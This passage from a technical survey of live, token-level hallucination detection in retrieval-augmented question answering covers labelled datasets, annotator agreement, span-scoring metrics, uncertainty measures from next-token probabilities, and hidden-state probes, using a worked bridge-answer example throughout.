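The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans, and a third review settled the larger differences. Two annotators who each marked 43% of answers at random, the share with a hallucination in the final data, would agree on about 51% of them. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.83 for whole answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. CH-Wang and colleagues had three annotators label each output and got kappas of only 0.39 to 0.55 on summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions.

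Annotators can agree with each other and still miss hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* compares the original labels with a refined set and finds 1,546 cases that differ, including 676 in which the original annotators had marked nothing. The refined labels add 3,540 spans, equal to a quarter of the original total. Some of these are clear errors, such as a model writing "100 passengers and 5 crew" when the source describes 100 sick people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew. But more than half of the added spans are generalisations or inferences stated as fact, and reasonable annotators could differ on many of those. Flagging such a span lowers a detector's precision under the original labels but raises it under the refined ones.

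The six models also date from 2023. *LEMON* (2026) extends the corpus to three newer models, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Qwen2.5 models, and uses a larger Qwen model to mark the hallucinated spans. In a check of these labels, the main error was marking too much text, especially in list-like answers to questions, and clear misses were rare.

### Other labelled question-answering data

Only some of the available datasets contain grounded answers:

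| Dataset | Amount labelled | Who labelled it | Unit labelled | Did the answering model have the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | 5,934 answers | Two people per answer | Span | Yes |
| HalluRAG | 19,731 sentences | GPT-4o | Sentence | Yes, though half the prompts were built without the relevant one |
| PsiloQA | 70,044 answers | GPT-4o | Span | No |
| Mu-SHROOM | 2,401 answers | At least three people per answer | Span | No |

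Ridder and Schilling built the HalluRAG dataset from recent Wikipedia facts. GPT-4o compared each sentence with the passage, the correct answer and the rest of the response, then made four yes-or-no judgements: whether the sentence conflicts with the passage, whether the passage supports it, whether it contains factual information, and whether it fails to give a clear answer. A fixed table converted each combination of judgements into "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "invalid", with different rules for answerable and unanswerable prompts. These labels matched human labels for 97.8% of 274 sentences.

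HalluRAG has no token labels, so Furumai and colleagues made some by marking every token in a hallucinated sentence. On the bridge answer, this method would mark all 15 words, nine of them wrongly. A detector that flagged only the two hallucinated stretches would have a recall of 0.4 against these labels, so token-level scores on HalluRAG are closer to sentence-level scores.

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduces PsiloQA, a dataset covering 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages, and 24 other models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then marked where each answer departed from the reference answer and the passage. Rykov and colleagues estimate that the labelling cost $535, compared with about $3,000 for the much smaller question-answering part of RAGTruth. A model that copies out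 an answer to mark it may change the wording. Rykov and colleagues discarded such cases, while Min and colleagues, who combine several critiques of each answer, match the altered fragments back to the original.

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a shared task in 14 languages. The organizers wrote questions that a given Wikipedia page could answer. For each question, they picked a model answer that seemed to contain errors. Annotators checked the answer against the page but could also consult other Wikipedia articles.

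PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM are useful for detectors that compare a text with a passage, but much less useful for studying why a model departs from a passage, because the models answered without one. Their error rates are also atypical. About 80% of PsiloQA answers contain a hallucination, compared with 29% in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

Human labels contain errors, as model labels do. For a newer RAG benchmark, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that individual annotators were only about 77% accurate after two rounds of training, and 89% when two of them agreed. They were labelling whole sentences, so they didn't have to decide where an error begins, as token labelling requires.

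### Where an error begins and ends

Three annotators could find the same mistake in the bridge answer and mark different spans. One might mark only "1934", because replacing the year is enough to correct the sentence. Another might mark "in 1934", the phrase that gives the time, and the third might mark "opened in 1934", the claim that the passage contradicts.

One remedy is to ask annotators for the smallest span. CH-Wang and colleagues asked for the shortest spans that would need changing to make the output grounded, and counted a token as hallucinated if two of three annotators had included it. Vázquez and colleagues asked for the minimum number of characters to edit or delete. In a real case from Mu-SHROOM that closely resembles the bridge example, a model wrote that Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011, and the labelled span is just "2011" (Lee and Yu, 2025, *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task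 3*).

The rule helps but does not settle every case. Taken literally, it would mark only the "4" in "1934". Other errors can be fixed by several small repairs. In the ultrasound answer described earlier, the model recommended "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the RAGTruth annotation covers all eleven words. An editor could fix the advice by changing the two numbers to 24 and 30 or by changing "the best" to "good", and these repairs have no words in common.

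Disagreement over boundaries can lower agreement scores a good deal. Vázquez and colleagues take every character that at least one annotator marked, compute the share of annotators who marked it, and average these shares. Suppose three annotators choose the three versions of the bridge error. Together they mark 14 characters, counting spaces. All three mark four of the characters, two mark another three, and one marks the remaining seven:

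agreement = (4 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1/3) / 14 ≈ 0.60

On the Mu-SHROOM test sets, agreement ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. English had more annotators, which lowers this measure, but Vázquez and colleagues found that this did not explain the whole difference. The measure can make agreement look higher than it is, since two annotators who mark entirely different words still score 0.5.

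Vázquez and colleagues kept some of this disagreement in their scoring. They compared each system's marks with the majority's using intersection over union, which is the number of characters both marked divided by the number either marked. In the bridge example, the majority span is "in 1934", so a detector that flags only the year scores 4/7, or 0.57. They also measured how well a system's probabilities tracked the share of annotators who had marked each character.

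### Partial credit for spans

CH-Wang and colleagues deal with boundaries by giving partial credit. Let A be the set of annotated spans and P the set of predicted spans, with each span treated as a set of tokens. Recall is the average fraction of an annotated span that the predictions cover, and precision is the average fraction of a predicted span that the annotations cover:

recall = (1/|A|) Σ_{s in A} |s ∩ (all predicted tokens)| / |s|

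precision = (1/|P|) Σ_{t in P} |t ∩ (all annotated tokens)| / |t|

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose the annotator marks "opened in 1934" and the detector flags only "1934". Counting each word as one token, recall is 1/3, precision is 1, and F1 is 2 × (1/3) × 1 / (4/3) = 0.5. If the annotator marks only "1934" and the detector flags all three words, precision and recall swap and F1 is still 0.5. In both cases the detector found the error but lost half its score because it and the annotator disagreed about where the error starts. Requiring an exact match would reduce both scores to 0.

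The span measure also keeps long spans from dominating the score. The usual annotation of the bridge answer marks "1934" and "after six years of work" as separate spans. A detector that finds only the longer span gets a token-level F1 of 0.91, because it finds five of the six hallucinated tokens, while one that finds only the year gets 0.29. Under the span measure both score 0.67, because each found one of two errors. This seems closer to what a reader needs, since the wrong year is at least as harmful as the invented building time. Niu and colleagues instead count overlapping characters, so longer spans weigh more in their scores.

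### What rarity does to the scores

In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, roughly 5% of tokens are hallucinated. With a hallucinated share π, recall r and a share f of supported tokens wrongly flagged, precision is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.05, r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, precision is about 0.30, as in the earlier example. If half of all tokens were hallucinated, the same detector would have a precision of 0.89.

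This explains a pair of scores that may seem contradictory. On RAGTruth question answering, the best version of Furumai and colleagues' detector, CORTEX, had an AUROC of 0.937 but an AP of only 0.594. A simple model gives nearly the same pair. Suppose the scores of supported tokens follow a bell curve, and the scores of hallucinated tokens follow the same curve shifted up by 2.16 standard deviations. The AUROC is then 0.937. With 5% of tokens hallucinated, lowering the threshold gives:

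| Hallucinated tokens caught | Supported tokens flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.89 |
| 40% | 0.8% | 0.73 |
| 60% | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 9.3% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 18.9% | 0.20 |

Precision averaged over all levels of recall is about 0.60, so the rarity of hallucinated tokens alone can account for the low AP. AUROC is higher because it weights every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% equally, and most of that range is useless in practice. At 80% recall, this imaginary detector would falsely flag about 12 tokens in a 130-token answer that contained no errors, and at 40% recall it would still flag one.

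AP values are therefore hard to compare across datasets. On HalluRAG, each token takes its sentence's label, so about a quarter of all tokens are labelled as hallucinated. CORTEX had a lower AUROC (0.843) and a higher AP (0.750) on this dataset.

### Labels made with hindsight

For live detection, the biggest problem with these datasets is the one already seen with "19" and "after": annotators knew how each answer ended. With "1934" split in two, the labels for the bridge answer might compare as follows:

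| Token | Label from the finished answer | Label from the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | Supported | Supported |
| "19" | Hallucinated | Supported, since "1932" is still possible |
| "34" | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "after" | Hallucinated | Supported, since "after Mira Holt designed it" is still possible |
| "six" | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "years of work" | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

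Wide spans make the mismatch worse. In the ultrasound answer, the passage recommends 20 to 32 weeks for good pictures, so the text contains no error until the model writes "best", the tenth word of the marked span. A live detector that correctly passes the first nine words is still scored as having missed all nine. When HalluRAG's sentence labels are applied to each token, this problem affects every hallucinated sentence from its first word.

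A label conditioned on the prefix could take two forms. The stricter one, as in the table, would mark a token as hallucinated only if no reasonable continuation could leave it supported. The other would be the probability that the token ends up inside a hallucinated span when the model continues from that point. To estimate it, a researcher could sample 20 continuations after the word "after" and check each one. If 14 continued with something unsupported, the label would be 0.7.

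The second form is probably more useful for stopping an error early. A detector trained on hindsight labels but shown only the prefix minimizes the usual training loss by predicting this same probability, so hindsight labels can still train a live detector. They are less suitable for testing one, because if "after" leads to a hallucination 70% of the time, even a perfect live detector cannot tell at that word which answers will contain one. RAGTruth has only one answer per model and prompt, so we can't use it to measure how much this lowers live scores.

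CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the network may show signs of a hallucination some tokens before the labelled span, or only after it has processed part of the span. A detector that correctly detects those signs would then seem early or late.

As of July 2026, Beccard knew of no RAG corpus with prefix-conditioned labels (*LettucePrevent*, 2026). The closest dataset, from *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers long step-by-step reasoning. A Claude model gave each sentence, rather than each token, two labels: whether it introduced an error, and whether the reasoning so far had gone wrong. The second label can return to "correct" if the reasoning model repairs its mistake. But the labels rely on hindsight, because the annotating model was told whether the final answer was right and instructed to make the labels fit that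 outcome. Lu and colleagues also discarded any case where the last label and the outcome disagreed.

A limited version for grounded answers might not take much work. For each of the 2,927 spans in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, an annotator could read forward one word at a time and mark the first word that rules out every continuation the passage supports. This would give the existing spans stricter labels, but not the probabilities, which require new samples from the models.

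## Uncertainty in the next-token probabilities

Next-token probabilities require the least extra computation of any live signal, because the model has already computed them. If hallucinations tend to occur where those probabilities are spread over several options, a detector can find some of them without training data or a second model. It also doesn't have to wait a step, unlike a detector that reads hidden states. However, this signal has mostly been weak when the model answers from a given passage.

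### Two measures of uncertainty

The negative log-probability of token i is

n_i = −log p(token i | question, passage, tokens 1 to i−1)

It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and grows as the probability falls. Many papers report perplexity instead, which for a single token is 1/p and so ranks tokens in the same order. Entropy describes the whole distribution, whichever token the decoding rule picks:

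H_i = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Here v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model has written "opened in 19" in the bridge answer, and only four continuations have any real probability. With natural logarithms, a confident and an uncertain model might compare as follows:

| | "32" | "34" | "33" | "30" | Entropy |
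|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Uncertain | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.11 |

Greedy decoding gives "32" in the confident case, with a negative log-probability of 0.04, and "34" in the uncertain case, with 0.80. Negative log-probability and entropy both correctly rank the wrong year as riskier. The two measures diverge when sampling draws an unlikely token. If the confident model draws "34", the negative log-probability rises to 3.91, but the entropy is still 0.21.

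### The first token of a hallucinated span

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh tested these measures on RAGTruth. They recomputed the logits for answers by Mistral-7B and the three Llama-2 models. These answers contain 6,857 hallucinated spans in total. The scores use no text after the token being scored, so they count as live.

Snel and Oh grouped hallucinated tokens by their position in the hallucinated span and compared each group with the supported tokens. For the first token, entropy and perplexity reached an AUROC close to 0.8 with all four models. For later tokens, every measure they tried had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5. Because the median span is six to eight tokens long, most hallucinated tokens come after the first and are nearly undetectable with these measures.

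The reason is that each probability takes the prefix as given. Here are some invented probabilities for the second error in the bridge answer:

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "after" | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| "six" | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| "years" | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| "of" | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| "work" | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The sentence could have ended before "after", and many numbers could have followed that word. But once the model has written "after six", "years" is the obvious next word, whether or not the passage supports the claim. Likewise, once the model has written "1934", it can assign the year a high probability in a later sentence because it is copying from its own answer.

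The uncertainty sometimes falls on a later token than the first. If the tokenizer splits "1934" into "19" and "34", the uncertainty is probably on "34", because the correct year also begins with "19". Snel and Oh also calculated AUROC within each answer and found the same pattern on average, but how detectable the first token was varied widely. They pooled all three RAGTruth tasks, so the figure for question answering alone could be different.

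The 0.8 may also partly reflect how hard it is to predict the first token of a phrase, whether the phrase is hallucinated or supported. "Mira" is harder to predict than "Holt" because a name, like an invented detail, begins with a choice among many options. The comparison set contained all kinds of supported tokens, many of which continue a word or phrase. A stricter test would compare the first tokens of hallucinated spans with the first tokens of supported names, dates and numbers.

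Even if we accept the figure of 0.8, it is too low for a useful alarm. Under the simple bell-curve model used earlier for CORTEX, a threshold that catches half of these first tokens also flags about 12% of supported tokens, or about 15 false alarms in a 130-token answer with no errors.

### Averaging over all hallucinated tokens

Most evaluations pool all hallucinated tokens, which hides the stronger signal at the start of a span. If w_k is the share of hallucinated tokens at position k, and each position is compared with the same supported tokens, then

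AUROC = Σ_k w_k AUROC_k

For spans of seven tokens, with 0.8 for the first token and, say, 0.52 for each of the other six, the pooled figure is (0.8 + 6 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.56. Long spans contribute more late tokens, so the mean length matters more than the median. With RAGTruth's mean of 9.4 tokens, the pooled figure falls to 0.55.

Furumai and colleagues got an even lower figure when they used negative log-probability as a baseline for CORTEX. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, its AUROC was about 0.47 and its AP about 0.05, roughly what guessing would give. On HalluRAG, its AUROC was about 0.49. But the probabilities came from running Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of Mistral-7B on the finished answers, not from the models that wrote them. A model can assign a low probability to another model's harmless phrasing, so these results don't show how well the writing models' own probabilities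 would have detected hallucinations.

Results for whole answers suggest that this mismatch is not the main problem. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, three of the models that wrote the answers in RAGTruth. On RAGTruth's questions, perplexity averaged over the answer had AUROCs of 0.64, 0.48 and 0.46. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) used four models that had not written the answers and got AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62.

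Kuleshova and colleagues got somewhat better results, 0.62 to 0.67, using the highest entropy anywhere in the answer. This fits the first-token finding, since a maximum preserves a brief spike that an average would dilute. Answer length may also raise these scores, because longer answers have more chances of a high maximum and, in RAGTruth, more hallucinations.

### Comparing several sampled answers

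A system can also sample several answers to the same prompt and look for instability. Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, generates n answers and computes the variance of the log-probabilities at each position t:

V_t = (1/n) Σ_j (log p_t^(j) − μ_t)²

Here p_t^(j) is the probability of the t-th token in answer j, and μ_t is the mean of the n log-probabilities. Kumar uses three answers and flags a position if the variance V_t exceeds 0.5. If the year tokens in three bridge answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05, V_t is 1.02 and the method flags the year.

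But the variance can be 0 even when the three answers are all different, for example if they give three different years, each with a probability of one third. The formula also compares tokens by position rather than meaning. If one answer begins "It was designed by Mira Holt" and another "Mira Holt designed it", the formula compares "It" with "Mira".

Kumar tested the method on 100 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, with each passage cut to 300 characters to encourage hallucination. It flagged 72% of tokens from GPT-Neo 125M, 65% from Falcon 1B and 27% from Mistral 7B. Kumar reads these as hallucination rates, but nobody labelled the tokens, so the accuracy of the flags is unknown. Kumar also found that answers shorter than 15 tokens rarely vary enough for the method to work, which rules out many replies to factual questions.

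Sampling three full answers in a live system takes three times the computation of generating one, though running them in parallel limits the extra delay. The answers also diverge after the first difference in wording, so comparing them reveals little about later tokens in the answer the user sees. A system could instead sample new continuations from the current prefix. With three ten-token continuations at each position of a 130-token answer, it would generate 3,900 extra tokens, or 30 times the length of the answer. Sampling only where entropy is high would reduce this computation, but it would miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

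For short answers, the extra samples may add little. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters trivia questions without giving them a passage. They measured entropy over the 100 most probable options for the first meaningful token of the answer. This entropy predicted whether the answer was correct, with a mean AUROC of 0.82. Sampling ten more answers and grouping them by meaning gave 0.79 and took about eleven times as much compute for generation.

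The difference was statistically significant in only three of six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as matching. Their shortcut works only if the answer begins with the fact in question. In the bridge answer, the first token gives no information about the opening year.

### Confident errors

A model can also give a hallucinated token a high probability. If the confident model in the first table assigned 0.96 to "34" and 0.02 to "32", the entropy would still be 0.21 and the chosen token's negative log-probability would still be 0.04. The distribution would have the same shape as for a confident correct answer, so a detector needs other information to detect the error, such as how the token's probability changes when the passage is removed.

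In their first experiment on grounded question answering, Ansari and Agrahari had models insert one unsupported detail into an answer, then matched the altered answers with faithful ones of similar length. Perplexity separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91 across four models and two datasets. Because the errors were planted, this result is weak evidence of how well perplexity detects errors that models make on their own.

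They then collected naturally generated answers and had a language model judge whether the passages supported them. When the models received only the top-ranked passage, the AUROC fell to 0.29 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, meaning that unsupported answers were usually more probable than supported ones. Some of these unsupported answers filled a gap in the passage from the model's memory, while others declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question. The exact values are uncertain, especially for Qwen, which gave only 7 supported answers out of 100.

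With a second passage, the AUROC rose to about 0.75 in both cases, but for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA it was only 0.63. So uncertainty seems more useful when the passages contain the answer, which is also when an answerability check cannot help. But even then, a model can give a wrong token a high probability, as it could with the outdated "20%" in the earlier tax example.

Models can be confidently wrong even about things they otherwise get right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model could consistently answer correctly, then changed the prompt, for instance to sound like a child asking for help with a school project. The model now answered some questions wrongly, and between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones.

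Models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, gave their errors higher probabilities. In one setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues gave the models no passage, so these percentages don't carry over directly to answers based on one.

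### Uncertainty without an error

Probabilities can also be spread out because there are several good ways to say the same thing. Suppose the model has written "It was designed by Mira Holt and" and gives "opened" and "was" probabilities of 0.3 each, and "it" and "first" 0.2 each. All four can lead to a correct sentence, but the entropy is 1.37, higher than the 1.11 for the uncertain choice of year. A detector that flags the year for its high entropy would also flag this harmless choice.

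This may help explain why Obeso and colleagues found entropy and perplexity more useful for short answers than for long ones. They scored each name, date or other entity by its most uncertain token. AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.94 on short trivia answers and 0.64 to 0.76 on two sets of long answers, which leave more room for different phrasings. The models in this test answered without a passage.

Copying from a passage can raise uncertainty too. Kuleshova and colleagues studied induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern from earlier text. If the passage contains "opened in 1932", an induction head makes "1932" more likely when "opened in" appears again. When the researchers disabled the five strongest induction heads, entropy on correct answers rose, so the heads make the model more confident overall. But the heads also activate "entropy neurons", which flatten the output distribution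 much as a higher temperature would. This partly cancels the gain in confidence and could make some correctly copied answers look like possible hallucinations.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is an attempt to remove uncertainty about wording. A separate language-inference model sorts the most probable alternatives to the chosen token into those that preserve the meaning and those that contradict it:

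CCP = −log (Σ_same p / Σ_same or contradicting p)

Ideally, "opened" and its harmless alternatives all count as the same, so the score is −log 1 = 0. For the uncertain year, the alternatives contradict "34", so the score stays at −log 0.45 = 0.80. The method can run while the model answers, but it needs several comparisons per token.

CCP has improved only slightly on plain token probability. On PsiloQA's English answers, which were written without the passage, Rykov and colleagues measured an AP of 59.4 out of 100 for plain token probability and 62.5 for CCP. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, using probabilities from other models. With probabilities from Llama-3-8B, negative log-probability, entropy and CCP all had an AUROC of 0.57.

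The Focus method did better there, with an AUROC of 0.78. It scores only keywords, such as names, and adds to each score 0.9 times an attention-weighted average of the scores of earlier tokens. If "1934" was uncertain, "six" and "years" can take on some of that uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues found that models became more confident towards the end of a sentence, while hallucinations rose from 9% of the first six words to 36% of the last six. Passing uncertainty forward counteracts this pattern. On PsiloQA, however, Focus reached an AP of only 63.6. Passing uncertainty forward also caused more false alarms late in sentences, because correct words received it too.

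## Reading hallucination from the model's hidden states

A hidden state holds much more information than the next-token probabilities the model computes from it. In Llama-2-13B, for example, each token has a vector of 5,120 numbers at each of 40 layers. If some pattern in these numbers differs between supported and hallucinated tokens, a small classifier, called a probe, can learn it from labelled examples.

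### How a probe scores a token

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose each hidden state had only three numbers, and training had produced w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.5. If the state for "1934" in the bridge answer is (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), then w·h + b is 1.0 and the probe gives a hallucination probability of 0.73. If the model had instead written "1932", with the state (0.5, −1.2, −0.5), the sum would be −1.0 and the probability 0.27.

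To train a probe, researchers run labelled answers through the language model and save the hidden state of every answer token. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to reduce a loss. The loss is −log p for each hallucinated token and −log(1 − p) for each supported one.

The probe computes a score for each token as soon as the model has processed it. For Llama-2-13B, this takes about 5,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 13 billion for the model to process the token, so the probe adds negligible computation.

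### Three probes that can run live

CH-Wang and colleagues published an early and detailed test of such probes in December 2023. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention and feed-forward step, for a total of 80 probes in Llama-2-13B. Their linear probe applies the formula above to the state h_i of answer token i.

Their attention-pooling probe also uses the states of earlier answer tokens. It replaces h_i with a weighted average:

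p_i = σ(w·h̄_i), where h̄_i = Σ_{j=1}^{i} α_{i,j} h_j

α_{i,j} = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_{k=1}^{i} exp(q·h_k)

The vector q, which is learned in training, determines how much weight each token gets. In the bridge answer, the state at "six" might show clear signs of an unsupported claim, while the state at "years" shows hardly any. The average at "years" still includes the state at "six", so the score can stay high for the rest of the span.

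The ensemble probe combines the scores of the 80 single probes, with one learned weight β for each layer l and type of step m:

p_i = σ(Σ_{l,m} β_{l,m} p_{l,m,i})

All three probes can run as the model generates its answer, because none of their formulas uses a hidden state later than token i. The pooling probe needs only two running totals, one of exp(q·h_j) and one of exp(q·h_j)h_j, which it updates with each new token. The ensemble needs 80 scores per token, but they all come from the same pass through the model.

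### Results on summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions

CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B perform three tasks, none of them question answering. It summarised news articles, continued conversations using a given sentence of background knowledge, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. The researchers adjusted the prompts to get both grounded and hallucinated outputs, so the hallucination rates below are not typical of ordinary use. For comparison, a professional annotator who had studied the training labels marked the test outputs. Tuned guessing assigns labels at random, at the rate that gives the best F1.

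| | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled outputs | 4,684 | 924 | 4,998 |
| Outputs with a hallucination | 28% | 70% | 54% |
| Span F1, tuned guessing | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Span F1, best single linear probe | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Span F1, best single pooling probe | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Span F1, ensemble of pooling probes | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
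| Span F1, expert annotator | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The probes clearly beat guessing on summaries and restaurant descriptions. On dialogue they beat it by only 0.06, because hallucinations were so common that guessing already scored well. The annotation rules also inflated the guessing score by counting a reply that contained only an opinion as one long hallucination. The more complex probes did only slightly better than the best linear one.

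A probe that scores higher than the expert agrees more closely with the three annotators who made the reference labels, but it isn't necessarily better at identifying what the article supports. A probe trained on thousands of their labels can learn their habits, and the annotators agreed with one another least often on summaries.

Probes for whole outputs reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4 and generally improved up to layers 10 to 20. Feed-forward steps carried a slightly stronger signal of hallucination than attention steps.

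CH-Wang and colleagues fed the same outputs through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, trained new probes on the resulting hidden states, and found no statistically significant difference in detection across model sizes.

In a test on edited news summaries, extrinsic hallucinations were easier to detect than intrinsic ones at every layer. If this also holds for question answering, the added detail "after six years of work" should be easier to catch than the wrong date "1934". That would be useful because added detail is the most common error in RAGTruth's answers, but contradictions are often more harmful.

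The probes transferred unevenly to new tasks and new kinds of error. CH-Wang and colleagues tested this on whole outputs, using probes trained on other tasks and probes trained on the same task but with errors that people had created by editing. The table gives F1 on natural errors:

| Test task | Trained on the same task | Trained on the other two tasks | Trained on edited errors | Tuned guessing |
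|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The task-transfer probes were all trained on the same reduced amount of data. With the full data, probes trained on natural errors from the same task scored 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90. These scores are the fairer comparison for the edited errors.

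CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that probes generalise poorly. This holds for restaurant descriptions, where the transferred probes did no better than guessing. But on summaries, probes trained without summaries did almost as well as probes trained on them. F1 also depends on the threshold for flagging. A probe trained only on summaries had an F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions, far below guessing, so it must have flagged very few of the hallucinations. It might still have tended to score hallucinations above correct text, in which case a new threshold would have recovered part of the loss.

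### Probes for invented names and dates

Obeso and colleagues applied the same idea to larger models and much longer answers. Their models weren't given a passage, so the results show how well a probe can work on long text but are only indirect evidence about answers based on a passage.

The training data comes from long, detailed answers that five models wrote about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to check each name, date, citation or other entity in the answers. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude judged it unsupported or if there was too little evidence.

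A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled entities. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Random labeling errors lower a probe's measured score, but a probe can also learn Claude's systematic mistakes, which would raise the score.

The usual token-by-token loss causes trouble when only one token in a labelled span is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined it with a span-max loss, which looks only at the highest score in each span:

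L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_{i in s} p_i)

BCE is the loss described above, −log p for a hallucinated item and −log(1 − p) for a supported one. y_i is the label for a token, and y_s is the label for a span. The weight w_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from the token loss to the span-max loss.

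Suppose an annotator marks "in 1934" in the bridge answer, and a probe gives the tokens "in", "19" and "34" scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Without the weights, the token loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71, nearly all from "in" and "19". To reduce the loss, the probe would have to flag those tokens too. But the model has the same hidden states at "in" and "19" when it goes on to write the correct year, "1932", so higher scores there would cause false alarms on correct answers.

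The span-max loss for the same scores is only 0.11, because one high score is enough in a hallucinated span. In a supported span, every token has to score low, because the loss uses the highest score. The loss therefore reduces the harm from labels made with hindsight.

However, it does not reward early detection. For "after six years of work", a high score on only the last word, "work", would satisfy it, and by then the user may have read the whole claim.

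Obeso and colleagues also trained probes together with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the language model. With the adapters, training can change the model's hidden states, whereas an ordinary probe only reads them.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA probe 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups, had 0.71. With thresholds set so that each method wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe detected 72% of hallucinated entities, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%. The evaluation scored each entity by its highest-scoring token and ignored all other text, so these figures are not comparable with AUROCs over every token.

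Adapters can also change what the model writes. To limit this, the researchers penalized next-token probabilities that differed from the original model's. With the penalty, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B still had an AUROC of 0.89, and a judge model slightly preferred the modified model's answers to the original's, with a win rate of 52.8%.

The probes transferred well between models. When a probe attached to one model scored text written by another, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. Transfer between kinds of text was weaker. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, so ease of labeling alone is a poor reason to train on short factual questions.

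Obeso and colleagues then used the live scores to decide when a model should abstain. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system stopped as soon as any token's score passed a threshold and replaced the answer with a reply such as "I don't know". Without this monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Lower thresholds raised the share of attempted answers that were correct. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical.

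A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with several layers, can learn patterns that a linear probe cannot. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) compared the two on the same kind of data, again with no passage. With Qwen2.5-7B, the MLP raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 on long factual answers and from 0.83 to 0.92 on trivia, but lowered it from 0.96 to 0.95 on medical answers.

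These results are hard to trust. The reported accuracy and AUROC are identical to four decimal places for every probe and dataset, which suggests a mistake. Perplexity also had an AUROC of 0.30 on trivia, where Obeso and colleagues measured 0.81 to 0.90, although the two experiments used different models.

### Probes trained on grounded question answering

Ridder and Schilling's HalluRAG classifiers are MLPs that take the hidden state of a sentence's last token as input. They can run during generation, but can score a sentence only once it is complete. On a balanced test set, their average accuracy ranged from 60 to 66% for Llama-2-7B and from 67 to 75% for Mistral-7B, depending on the layer and the type of state.

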